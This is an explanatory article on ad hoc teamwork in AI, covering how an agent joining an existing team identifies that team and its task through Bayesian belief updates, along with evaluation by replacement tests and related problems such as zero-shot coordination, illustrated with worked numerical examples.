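# Ad hoc teamwork: how an agent placed in an existing team recognises the team and its task, and helps

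## What it means to join a working team without preparation

Ad hoc teamwork is a research problem in artificial intelligence in which a single agent, a robot or a program, joins a team already at work and has to be useful straight away. The agent and the team have had no chance to agree on a plan, roles or a way of communicating. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), the standard statement of the problem, begins with a human example. A traveller is walking through a park in a foreign country and does not speak the language. A cyclist falls and is badly injured, and the traveller and a few strangers run over to help. Somebody should call an ambulance, somebody should check that the cyclist is breathing, and somebody should look for a doctor or a police officer, but nobody knows who has a phone, who has had first-aid training or who can run fast.

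Everyone in the park wants the same thing. The difficulty is that the right action for each person depends on the others. A traveller with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless one of the strangers is a doctor, in which case the traveller should find another way to help. The right action also depends on what the others know, such as the emergency number, and how they will react. If the traveller suddenly runs off to fetch help, the strangers may not understand why.

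People routinely cope with joining a team without preparation. Stone and colleagues argued that software agents had mostly not needed to, because one group of developers usually built the whole team and could tune its members to one another. They expected that to change as agents stayed in service longer. Rescue robots from different parts of the world might meet at an earthquake site, and a new trading program might have to work with old ones that nobody can alter. As a precedent, they cited the "Y2K bug", for which businesses called COBOL programmers out of retirement because almost nobody else could still change vital programs. They challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute.

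Part of the idea predates 2010. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a robot soccer player that joins an existing team it knows nothing about, and proposed two ways for it to fit in, one adaptive and one predictive. The situation resembles a pickup game, in which strangers meet at a pitch and play, a comparison Stone and colleagues also use. A good human player takes the middle of the field among weaker players and a supporting role among stronger ones, and a robot that finds its team has no goalkeeper should go in goal. In ordinary robot soccer, by contrast, developers design a whole team together and give it agreements about positions and signals before the match.

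### What the newcomer can count on

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent has not coordinated with its teammates beforehand, it cannot control them, and they all share a common objective.

No prior coordination means that nobody can assign roles beforehand or train the agents together. The newcomer may still know some of its teammates' habits or goals, either from an expert who has dealt with them or from general rules based on earlier games. For example, a soccer player can assume that a fast teammate is a good striker and play accordingly, even if the two have never played together. An agent may even have met every team it could face. If nobody tells it which one it has joined, it still has to work that out, but this is a different and easier problem than joining a team it has never met.

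The ad hoc agent also cannot rewrite its teammates' behaviour or change the rules of the environment, for instance by giving everyone better eyesight. It can act within those rules, for instance by picking up a box, and it can influence its teammates through the behaviour they already have. Stone and colleagues describe a case with a row of slot-machine arms and two players who take turns. The ad hoc agent knows what every arm pays on average. Its teammate does not know this, cannot reach the best arm, and pulls whichever arm within its reach has paid best so far. The two cannot talk, but the ad hoc agent can pull one of the arms its teammate can reach. It earns less on that turn, but the teammate sees the result and can choose better afterwards while still following its own rule.

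Finally, the teammates pursue the common task. In the 2010 formulation, everyone's interests coincide exactly. Mirsky and colleagues also allow teammates to have private aims, provided these do not conflict with the shared one. For example, a forward whose contract pays a bonus for goals may dribble when a pass looked better, but is still trying to win the match. Teammates do not have to know that they are in a team with the newcomer. An old program that has no representation of other agents can still be a good teammate, and Stone and colleagues regard such unaware teammates as the simplest case to study.

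### Two teams are two environments

Researchers use the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of an agent that makes one decision after another, to state precisely what the newcomer has to find out. Ribeiro (2025) gives a version suited to this problem in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*, a doctoral thesis from Lisbon. At each time step, the environment is in some state x, a complete description of the situation, including where everyone stands and whether the door is open. The agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state y with probability P(y | x, a), and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

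A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is judged by its expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. Solving an MDP means finding a policy whose expected return is at least as high as any other's from every starting state. Standard algorithms can find such a policy when the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards and the number of states is manageable.

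In a team, the next state depends on what everybody does. Write b for the combined action of all the teammates, so that the environment moves according to P(y | x, a, b). Ribeiro treats the teammates as a single "meta agent", which keeps the notation short however many there are: three teammates with five possible moves each have 125 combined actions, and b stands for any one of them. Suppose now that the team follows a fixed policy and takes combined action b in state x with probability π(b | x). What the newcomer faces is then an average over everything the team might do:

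P(y | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, a, b) · π(b | x), where the sum runs over all team actions b.

The team no longer appears on the left-hand side of the equation. Its behaviour is now included in the probabilities that the newcomer's actions succeed or fail, just as friction or wind would be.

Suppose a heavy door opens only if two agents push it at the same moment, and a newcomer has a single teammate. If the teammate pushes 90% of the time, the newcomer's push opens the door with probability 0.9. If the teammate pushes only 10% of the time, that probability is 0.1. The newcomer's Markov decision process (MDP) therefore has different transition probabilities with each teammate, even though the door and the newcomer's action are the same.

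If opening a door earns 5 points and each push by the newcomer loses 1, the newcomer should push with the 90% team and leave the door alone with the 10% team. With the 90% team, the door takes about 1.1 pushes on average, so pushing until it opens earns roughly 3.9 points. With the 10% team, it takes ten pushes on average, so pushing until it opens loses 5 points. Leaving the door alone earns nothing with either team. Each choice is a best response, which *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, defines as a policy that achieves the highest expected return with the given teammates.

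A best response can be very different from the best plan for the whole team. If both agents pushed at once, the door would open at the first attempt and earn 4 points, but the newcomer cannot carry out that plan with the 10% team because it controls only one of the two pushes. A low score from a best response may therefore reflect a weak team. A best response also need not look cooperative. In the slot-machine case, it can mean skipping the best arm for a turn, because the teammate reacts to what it sees.

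A change of task also makes a different MDP. If the team wants the door shut rather than open, the rewards change, though the transition probabilities may stay the same. When both team and task are uncertain, the newcomer faces one of several team-task combinations, each an environment with its own best response. Recognising the team and its task then amounts to identifying the environment.

The reduction is valid only if the team's policy is fixed and depends only on the present state. Ribeiro assumes a team of constant size whose members do not change their behaviour. If a teammate pushes less often after each failure, the state has to include the number of past failures for the sum to be valid. If the teammate is itself learning how to work with the newcomer, the environment changes as the newcomer acts in it. In 2010, Stone and colleagues wrote that an agent facing a fixed strategy should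 learn that strategy and play the best response, but that an adaptive teammate can make even the simplest repeated game intricate to analyse.

### Evidence, and seeing only part of the state

A newcomer that does not know its environment has to infer it, using Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the probability it gave each possibility by how likely that possibility made the latest observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent's belief is this set of probabilities, updated after each observation. Suppose the newcomer at the door gives the two teams equal odds and can see the door but not its teammate. If it pushes and the door opens, the 90% team gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the 10% team gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If the door had stayed shut, the 90% team would have ended up with 0.1 and the 10% team with 0.9, and after a second failed push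 the newcomer would give the 90% team only about one chance in eighty. The agent would have learned nothing by waiting instead of pushing, since the door then stays shut with either team.

So far the newcomer has seen the whole state at every step, but often it cannot. A soccer robot sees only what is in front of its camera, and a robot in a building sees only one room. Mirsky and colleagues class this partial observability as a variation on the basic problem rather than part of its definition. The matching model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and, for each state and action, the probability of each observation. Instead of the state y, the agent receives an observation z, which may be incomplete or wrong, and it keeps a belief about which state it is in.

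Here is one update of such a belief. The newcomer knows it is with the 90% team and that the door is shut. It pushes, and before looking, it gives the door a 0.9 chance of being open. Its sensor is right 80% of the time and now reads "shut". An open door would produce that reading with probability 0.2, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A shut door would produce it with probability 0.8, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After rescaling, the chance that the door is open is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The agent should still believe that the door is probably open, despite the reading from its only sensor. In general, the agent works out where its action is likely to have led from each state it might have been in, then weights each resulting state by how likely that state was to produce the observation.

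A noisy sensor also weakens the agent's evidence about the team. Suppose the newcomer that gives the two teams equal odds looks at the door through the same sensor. It pushes and reads "open". The probability of that reading is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 with the 90% team and 0.26 with the 10% team. The newcomer's belief in the 90% team therefore rises to 0.74, compared with 0.9 when it saw the open door clearly. It needs more steps to become equally sure, and it is less useful in the meantime.

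*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) models each combination of team and task as one POMDP. It folds the teammates' policy into the transition probabilities, as in the door example, and lets the newcomer see only observations. The newcomer's actions and possible observations must be the same in every POMDP, but the states, rules and rewards may differ. The newcomer has to maintain a belief about which POMDP it is in and, within each POMDP, a belief about the current state.

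### The replacement test

A team's score alone doesn't show how good an agent is at ad hoc teamwork, because the score reflects the whole team. Stone and colleagues proposed a method for comparing two candidate agents, and most later evaluations are based on this method. The experimenter needs a domain from which to draw tasks, a way to score a team on a task, a pool of possible teammates, and a minimum score for a team to count as competent. In robot soccer, a task might be a match against a particular opponent, and the score might be the number of goals.

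1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw from the pool a random team of at least two agents whose expected score on that task reaches the minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put candidate A in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to A's total.
5. Put candidate B in the same place, run the same task, and add the score to B's total.
6. Repeat from the beginning. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

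Both candidates go through the same number of runs, so comparing totals is the same as comparing averages. They meet the same teams and tasks, so neither can win by drawing an easier team. The minimum score excludes teams that nobody could help. The candidates may know the domain and the pool of teammates in advance, but not which teammates they will get. The pool can be infinite, in which case knowing it means knowing some limits, such as a maximum teammate speed of two metres per second.

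The result applies only to that domain and that pool of teammates. An agent that does better than others with cautious teammates may do worse with reckless ones. The test also measures how much an agent helps, but not whether it recognises the team. If all the teams in the pool need much the same thing from a newcomer, an agent with one good all-round policy will do well without working out which team it has joined. To find out whether the agent recognised its team, an experimenter has to examine its beliefs separately.

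Raw scores travel badly from one task to another, because twenty steps may be quick on one map and slow on the next. Researchers have therefore taken to scaling them:

scaled score = (ad hoc agent − random agent) / (original member − random agent).

In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) score a newcomer on a scale where an agent that acts at random gets 0 and the member the newcomer replaced gets 1. They first run the original team, then replace a randomly chosen member with the agent under test and count the steps until the team finishes. They do 16 runs for each combination of agent, team, task and grid size. When the task was to gather apples together on a seven-by-seven grid, the original team needed 6.87 steps on average, the team with an agent acting at random needed 222.6, and the team with one version of their ad hoc agent needed 13.02. The ad hoc agent's score is (13.02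 − 222.6) / (6.87 − 222.6), or 0.97, even though its team took nearly twice as long as the original.

The random agent's score causes this. When it is very low, the scale stretches and almost any sensible agent lands near the top. When it is fairly high, small shortfalls look large. A scaled score is therefore hard to interpret without the raw figures. The 2023 experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues include two maps, named NTU and MIT, on which two agents must each reach a destination. Their ad hoc agent fell short of the reference agent by nearly the same amount on both, 0.81 points of reward on NTU and 0.78 on MIT. Its scaled scores were 91.9% on NTU and 99.5% on MIT, because random behaviour earned 88 points on NTU and minus 71 on MIT.

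The top of the scale also varies. In those 2023 experiments, 100% was the performance of a planner that saw the full state and knew both the task and the teammate, rather than that of the original member, so 0.92 there does not mean the same as 0.92 on the 2025 scale. When the original member does set the top, scores above 1 are possible, because that member may not have been a best response to its colleagues. On a seven-by-seven grid where the agents had to catch prey, with the task fixed and only the team uncertain, Ribeiro and colleagues report a score of 1.06. The team finished in 10.71 steps with the newcomer and in 16.69 with the agent it replaced.

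*JaxAHT* follows a more recent recommendation and divides the team's return by the return of a best response to the same teammates. This removes the random agent from the calculation and stops a weak team from lowering a good newcomer's score. However, nobody can compute the best response exactly in large problems, so researchers usually substitute a policy that has learned by trial and error with that one team. In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, agents that had trained with many different teammates sometimes achieved higher returns than this policy, and the developers had to raise their estimates of the best-response return to the highest returns they had seen.

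## How the problem differs from training a team and from meeting strangers

The replacement test applies to any newcomer, whether or not it has met the team before, but the two cases require different abilities. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro and colleagues say the agent must identify a team and task it already knows and help accordingly, "and/or" adapt to a team and task it has never met, without time to train from scratch. A supply teacher who has taught every class in a school but doesn't know which one is in the room has to identify the class, while one who is new to the school has to adapt. Both problems can arise together, since a known team may be doing something new, but *RecBayes* deals only with identification.

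An agent that only has to identify its team chooses from a fixed list of possible teams. If it has a good policy for each, it can fail only by choosing wrongly or too late. An agent that has to adapt may have no good policy for the team it joins.

### Where such an agent would be useful

The most obvious use for an ad hoc agent is to replace a broken machine. When a machine in an old system breaks down, its maker may no longer sell it, and rebuilding the system around a new design may cost too much. An agent that could work with the remaining machines as they are would keep the system running. The replacement test recreates this situation, but Ribeiro notes that researchers evaluate most ad hoc agents in simulation, so industrial use is still a goal.

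*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse in which a company can program only one of the robots, for instance because the rest run proprietary software. Some of the other robots slow down to avoid crashes, and some drive recklessly to meet a delivery target. The company's robot should hurry among cautious robots and take more care among reckless ones. This too is an illustration, but it suits identification well, because the company could watch each type of robot at work long before adding its own.

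Rescue robots are a more distant prospect. In *An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks*, Barrett and Stone (2012) took up the 2010 example of robots from many developers meeting at a disaster site. In *Role-Based Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Genter, Agmon and Stone (2013) presented the same scene as an ideal and wrote that most agents of the time could not collaborate with unknown teammates. A rescue robot would also meet machines that its developers had never seen, so identification alone would not be enough.

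Ad hoc teamwork already has a few small-scale uses. The RoboCup robot soccer competition introduced a Drop-in Challenge, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as a platform for developing and testing ad hoc teamwork. Ribeiro ran nine live trials with people and robots in a laboratory room, using three balls to represent toxic waste. Robots that join people in homes and hospitals are still a hope. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the idea to language models that must work together without shared training or an agreed protocol.

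### Neighbouring problems

Several other lines of research deal with agents that have to work together or take one another into account. They differ in what the agents start with, what the designer controls and what counts as success.

| Problem | Starting point | Under the designer's control | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a known team | Models of the possible teams and tasks, or policies for working with them | One agent | The team's result from the newcomer's first step |
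| Adapting to a new team | Experience of other teams, no model of this one | One agent | The team's result while the newcomer is still learning |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | The environment or a simulator | Usually every agent | The result after training |
| Zero-shot coordination | The environment, and a partner that prepared for the same test | The learning method on both sides | The result when separately trained partners first meet |
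| Few-shot teamwork | Groups skilled in different but related tasks | All the groups | The result after a period of adjustment |
| Interactive POMDP | Possible models of the other agents | One agent | That agent's own reward |

Agents trained together through multi-agent reinforcement learning can develop habits that suit one another but are useless with other partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course. Robots that train together will settle on swerving left or on swerving right, and either choice avoids a crash. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. Human designers can create the same dependence through the agreements that robot soccer teams make before a match. Genter and colleagues call these "locker-room agreements".

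A newcomer cannot agree with its new team on how to work together, and its performance counts from the moment it arrives. However, designers often use multi-agent reinforcement learning to build a library of policies, one for working with each possible team. The newcomer then has to find out which policy it needs.

Zero-shot coordination is closer to ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how separately trained agents could succeed at their first meeting. In their main example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The nine look alike, so two strangers who each choose one of them at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both players reason this way,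 they pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only unique one, and score 0.9.

If the partner trained by playing with copies of itself, it will have settled on one of the nine 1-point levers, since 1 point is the most a pair can score. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an ad hoc agent that has learned the best response to a population of such partners picks at random among those nine, because the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing.

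Repeated play changes the result. Suppose the same two agents play ten rounds and the partner always pulls the lever it settled on in training. An ad hoc agent that can see its partner's choice earns 0.11 points on average in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.1. Two zero-shot agents that keep pulling the 0.9 lever earn 9. If the ad hoc agent sees only its own reward, it must try the levers one at a time, and its average total falls to 6.

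Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination is a separate problem from ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues say it is, because in its pure form the agent has no time to update its policy after meeting its partner, and because the partner has prepared for the same kind of meeting. Ribeiro also separates the two, arguing that a zero-shot agent has a single partner and knows that this partner has computed an optimal joint policy, whereas an ad hoc agent may have old hand-written programs as teammates. But Mirsky and colleagues call zero-shot coordination a special case of ad hoc teamwork, in which the teammates' behaviour comes from a reward that is identical for everyone.

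Neither the number of agents nor a shared reward clearly separates the two problems. Hu and colleagues define theirs for any number of agents, and the slot-machine newcomer in the previous section had only one teammate. The 2010 statement of ad hoc teamwork also assumes that everyone's interests coincide exactly. The lever example suggests a firmer difference, which is that a zero-shot designer chooses a learning method for both sides. Once the partners exist, testing an agent with them is ad hoc teamwork with a narrow pool of teammates, as Mirsky and colleagues hold. But while zero-shot designers are still choosing the method, their choice also changes the partner, which the designer of an ad hoc agent cannot do.

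Researchers dispute how much the two sides may agree on beforehand. Hu and colleagues let designers agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for the actions. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the best algorithm under these rules still needs an arbitrary way of breaking ties, which is the kind of convention the problem was meant to exclude. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds.

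The label has also widened. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), the original problem required partners trained with the same algorithm, while later work also allows partners trained in other ways, and even people, which brings it closer to ad hoc teamwork. *CooT* (2025) uses "zero-shot" for agents that do not adapt during the interaction and "few-shot" for agents that adapt after a little experience. Because papers use the label differently, a reader comparing results has to check where the partners came from.

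In few-shot teamwork, agents can practise together and adjust to one another before they are scored, whereas an ad hoc agent gets no practice with its team and nobody can ask its teammates to adjust. *Few-Shot Teamwork* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) combines groups of agents that have mastered different tasks and gives them a related task that none has seen. Fosong and colleagues hope that progress on this problem will reduce the training a team needs for a complex task and help agents collaborate with unfamiliar teammates.

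The interactive POMDP is a mathematical framework that could describe many of these situations. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends an ordinary POMDP so that the agent's beliefs cover both the state of the environment and the possible models of the other agents. These models can include what the other agents believe, including their beliefs about the agent itself.

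A game with two doors illustrates the objection to treating other agents as noise in the transition probabilities. Behind one door is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that takes away 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, but it mishears 15% of the time. If another agent may open a door between two growls, the situation may have changed, so the second growl gives the listener less information. A listener with one fixed noise model also can never learn how the other agent behaves.

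This objection would apply to a newcomer that averaged all its possible teams into one model. It is weaker against a newcomer that keeps a separate model for each team and a belief about which one is right, as in the door example. Identifying a known team can be written as a simple interactive POMDP, with one fixed model per team and no beliefs about beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wrote for self-interested agents whose objectives may conflict, so their framework covers a wider range of objectives than ad hoc teamwork does. Ribeiro, however, distinguishes ad hoc teamwork from interactive POMDPs by saying that interactive POMDPs assume one reward shared by all agents. The wider framework needs more computation because beliefs about beliefs can nest without end, and in general an agent can only approximate the best plan.

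### Three measures of difficulty

Some known teams are much harder to help than others. Barrett and Stone proposed three measures for comparing ad hoc teamwork problems. Team knowledge is how well the agent can predict its teammates' actions before it meets them. Environment knowledge is how well it can predict the outcome and reward of a combination of actions. Reactivity is how much the teammates' actions depend on the agent's own.

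Both kinds of knowledge use the same formula:

knowledge = 1 − D(true, predicted) / D(true, uniform).

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and "uniform" means giving every possibility the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. If the prediction is worse than a uniform guess, a second formula applies and the score can fall to −1. Team knowledge is the average of these scores over all states and teammates.

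Barrett and Stone illustrate the measures with a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn a reward only if they match. The teammate either always takes the first action or copies whatever the ad hoc agent did last. The agent considers these equally likely, and the teammate is in fact a copier. After the agent takes the first action, both kinds of teammate would do the same, so the agent predicts perfectly and scores 1. After it takes the second, it considers either action equally likely and scores 0. Its team knowledge is therefore 0.5. Reactivity is 1, the maximum, because the copier's behaviour depends entirely on the agent's.

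In this game the agent has to try the second action to find out which kind of teammate it has, because both kinds respond identically for as long as it takes the first. Suppose matching on the first action scores 0.5 and matching on the second scores 1. Trying the second action loses half a point, because the teammate is still taking the first, but the teammate's next move shows which kind it is. If it is a copier, the pair can score 1 point a turn from then on. The figure of 0.5 for team knowledge does not reflect any of this, because it gives every state the same weight, including those in which all the possible teams behave alike.

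### What "unknown" means

In many papers, an "unknown" team is one of several known teams that the agent has not yet identified. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) presents an algorithm that identifies the task "from a pool of possible tasks". Ribeiro and colleagues developed this work in a 2023 paper, where they again describe helping unknown teams in unknown tasks and again rely on a library of possible models. In *RecBayes*, the "unknown environment" contains one of K team-task combinations, and the agent has trained in all of them.

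The usage is older than these papers. Barrett and Stone describe a pursuit game with "unknown behaviors", in which four predators must surround their prey. The ad hoc predator starts with a list of the behaviours its teammates may be following. Zorzi and colleagues' "new teammates" each follow one of a given set of policies. In the slides for their 2010 paper, Stone and colleagues describe unknown teammates as "programmed by others", which does not specify whether the agent has practised with them.

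Elsewhere, "unknown" has its ordinary meaning. The main question of Ribeiro's thesis is about "unknown teammates", and one chapter deals with teams the agent has never encountered.

The two meanings lead to very different failures. An agent with a library assigns probability only to the teams in that library, and Bayes' rule rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, so if the actual team is missing, the agent can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose the newcomer at the heavy door has a library containing the 90% team and the 10% team, but its actual team pushes 30% of the time, and the door opens on three of ten attempts. The newcomer gives odds of more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of the 10% team and leaves the door alone. If opening the door earns 5 points and each push loses 1, the newcomer misses out on about 1.7 points per door.

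### Cases on the boundary

The line between known and new is least clear when only part of the situation has changed. Suppose an agent has worked with team A in one environment and with team B in another, and now meets team A in B's environment. It knows both the team and the environment but has never seen them together. Ribeiro compares how two existing algorithms handle this case. One stores a single policy for each past situation, which mixes knowledge of the team with knowledge of the environment, so it has to learn the new combination from scratch. The other keeps separate models of the team and the environment and can combine them. Whether a situation counts as known therefore depends partly on how the agent stores its experience. Separate models help only if the stored model of team A still predicts the team's behaviour in the new environment.

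A team with one changed member raises a similar problem. Barrett and Stone list four behaviours for a predator in the pursuit game. If each of three teammates can follow any of the four, there are 20 possible teams, regardless of which teammate follows which behaviour. An agent that has practised only with teams whose members all behave alike has met four of the 20. If it treats the team as a single unit, as with Ribeiro's "meta agent", then a team with one changed member is new to it.

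If the agent instead models each teammate separately, four models are enough to describe all 20 teams. Mirsky and colleagues therefore consider planning with individual models more suitable than choosing among stored policies when the mix of teammates is likely to be new. The agent still has to work out a best response to the new mix, which can take a lot of computation.

A known team may also have learned since the agent last met it. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to learn, by methods the newcomer does not know, but Ribeiro assumes that they do not change. An outdated model can be worse than none. Suppose a teammate used to push the door 90% of the time and now pushes it 10% of the time. By Barrett and Stone's formula, an agent that still relies on the old figure scores about −0.47 for team knowledge, while an agent with no idea how the teammate behaves scores 0. If the agent's library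 also contains a team that pushes 10% of the time, however, the agent can recognise the new behaviour. For the purpose of helping, an agent knows a team if it has a model of how the team behaves now, regardless of what it remembers of the team's past.

### The objection from prior training

It may seem odd to call an agent's work ad hoc if it has trained with every team it could meet. The usual definitions partly support this objection. Mirsky and colleagues define the field as collaboration with "new teammates", and Barrett and Stone refer to previously unseen ones. On this view, using a library of known teams reduces ad hoc teamwork to ordinary training followed by a quick look-up.

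In ad hoc teamwork, only the newcomer prepares. In *RecBayes*, the agent updates its own policy while it practises with each team, but the team's policy stays fixed and the teammates have agreed to nothing. The ban on prior coordination rules out joint training but allows the newcomer to know about its teammates in advance. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an agent "must be prepared to cooperate with many types of teammates". Nobody tells the newcomer which team it has joined, and the right policy for one team may be harmful with another.

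In Ribeiro's account of the field, an agent that already knows both the task and the team's policy has only a planning problem, while one that has to learn everything after it arrives has only a reinforcement learning problem. Identifying a known team lies between the two. It is more than planning because the agent is uncertain which team it has joined.

This reply holds as long as the teammates did not learn alongside the newcomer during practice. If they did, the two sides have already coordinated, and the objection is correct. Even where the reply holds, it narrows the range of uses that can motivate the research. Results on identification support the warehouse case much better than the disaster case, because a company can practise with the few types of robot in its warehouse, but nobody can practise with every rescue robot in the world.

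Researchers also disagree about what the agent may see during training. ODITS, a 2021 method by Gu and colleagues, trains the agent with each team in a fully observable environment, where it sees the whole state and every teammate's actions. After deployment, the agent has to identify the team from partial observations. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues objected that such an environment may not be available, and that using one dilutes the purpose of ad hoc teamwork.

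The practical half of this objection is stronger. A designer with a good simulator can reveal everything during training, but people and proprietary robots do not report each action they take. The claim about purpose is harder to defend, because the replacement test scores an agent only after it joins the team and does not limit what the agent saw before. The alternative that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2023 also used privileged information, since it relied on human experts to model each team-task combination, and those experts had to know which states were possible and how the team behaved in them. *RecBayes* needs no expert and no access to states or teammates' actions, but its agent still receives rewards during practice and needs repeated access to every team it will later have to recognise.

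## The three parts of the problem: task, team and response

A newcomer can treat the team and its task as a single unknown, to be identified from a list of possible combinations. Melo and Sardinha (2016), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task*, instead divided the problem into three parts: identifying what the team is trying to achieve (task identification), identifying how teammates go about it (teammate identification), and choosing the newcomer's own actions accordingly (planning). They criticised almost all other researchers for skipping task identification by telling the newcomer the team's goal and leaving it to learn, at most, how its teammates behaved.

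In the 2026 version of *RecBayes*, Ribeiro and colleagues still use this division to sort earlier work, and they run separate experiments for an uncertain team, an uncertain task and both together. Zorzi and colleagues instead list four jobs: representing knowledge, modelling the teammates, generating a policy and adapting it. They assume the agent knows the task from the start. This suits their warehouse, where the company knows what it wants delivered, but it works much less well for an agent that takes over from a broken component, because the agent may not know which component it is replacing.

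### Why the parts do not come apart

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what someone wants from what they do. Its results explain why a newcomer cannot identify the task first and the team afterwards.

A soccer player who keeps kicking the ball into their own net may want to win but be confused about which end is which, or may want to lose and be good at it. Both explanations fit the same kicks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some way of turning rewards into actions that produces exactly that behaviour. More observation does not help, since their observer already predicts every action perfectly. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because "competent and wants to lose" is about as simple as "wants to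 win and reliably does the opposite of what it wants".

An observer therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two remaining problems. The observer may infer the wrong reward if its assumption is wrong. Even if the assumption is right, several reward functions may lead to the same behaviour, and the observer cannot tell them apart however long it watches. This ambiguity is harmless to a newcomer if all the rewards that fit the behaviour call for the same help, but sometimes they call for different help.

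Recognising the team also depends on knowing the task. If a predator in the pursuit game steps left, it may be heading straight for a prey on the left or going round a teammate to reach a prey above. An observer can't tell which habit it has without knowing which prey it is after. In practice, researchers fix one part of the problem to study the other. Most early work fixed the task and studied how to identify the team, while Melo and Sardinha fixed most of the team's behaviour and studied how to identify the task.

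They assume that the teammate knows the task and always plays a best response to the newcomer's recent actions, without mistakes. The teammate works out what each of its own actions would have earned on average against the newcomer's last N actions, and picks one of the best. With N = 1, it plays a best response to the newcomer's last action. This rule is a limited-memory version of what game theorists call fictitious play.

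This strong assumption settles most of teammate identification in advance. The only unknown about the team is how it chooses among equally good replies. Melo and Sardinha acknowledge that the assumption narrows the range of teammates. Their experiments are therefore mainly evidence about task identification and planning.

### Replacing one of two buyers

Their running example is an online shop that sells computer packages, each with a monitor and a desktop computer. Two old programs buy the parts and assemble them. One specialises in monitors, which need an LCD panel, and the other in desktops, which need a motherboard. The programs have started to fail, and rebuilding the system would cost too much, so whenever a program breaks down, the company replaces it with a general-purpose agent. Nobody tells the agent which program it is replacing.

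In every production cycle, the newcomer and the surviving program each buy one part, at the same time and without communicating. A panel costs $10 from supplier A and $7 from supplier B. A motherboard costs $7 from either. Shipping costs $2 from A and $5 from B, and the company pays it once if both parts come from the same supplier. A complete package sells for $25. If the two buyers have swapped specialities, assembly costs $2 more.

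Take a newcomer that is replacing the monitor specialist. If it buys a panel from A and its teammate buys a motherboard from A, the parts cost $17 and shipping $2, which leaves a profit of $6. If the newcomer buys the motherboard and the teammate the panel, again from A, the swap brings the profit down to $4. If both buy panels from A, they spend $22 and have nothing to sell. The profits for the task "replace the monitor specialist" are:

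| Newcomer buys | Teammate: panel from A | Teammate: panel from B | Teammate: motherboard from A | Teammate: motherboard from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel from A | −22 | −24 | 6 | 1 |
| Panel from B | −24 | −19 | 4 | 6 |
| Motherboard from A | 4 | 2 | −16 | −21 |
| Motherboard from B | −1 | 4 | −21 | −19 |

For "replace the desktop specialist", the $2 penalty moves to the other combinations:

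| Newcomer buys | Teammate: panel from A | Teammate: panel from B | Teammate: motherboard from A | Teammate: motherboard from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel from A | −22 | −24 | 4 | −1 |
| Panel from B | −24 | −19 | 2 | 4 |
| Motherboard from A | 6 | 4 | −16 | −21 |
| Motherboard from B | 1 | 6 | −21 | −19 |

In both tables, the best reply to any purchase is to buy the other part from the same supplier. Both tasks therefore have the same four equilibria, which are pairs of purchases where neither buyer would gain by changing alone. Two of these pairs earn $6 and two earn $4, but which ones earn $6 depends on the task.

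If the teammate looks back only one cycle, it answers a panel from B with a motherboard from B whichever program the newcomer has replaced. The newcomer can therefore predict every reply correctly for a thousand cycles without knowing its task, and can spend all of them in the wrong role, earning $4 instead of $6. It cannot detect the mistake from the teammate's behaviour, or from the profits, which Melo and Sardinha do not let it see.

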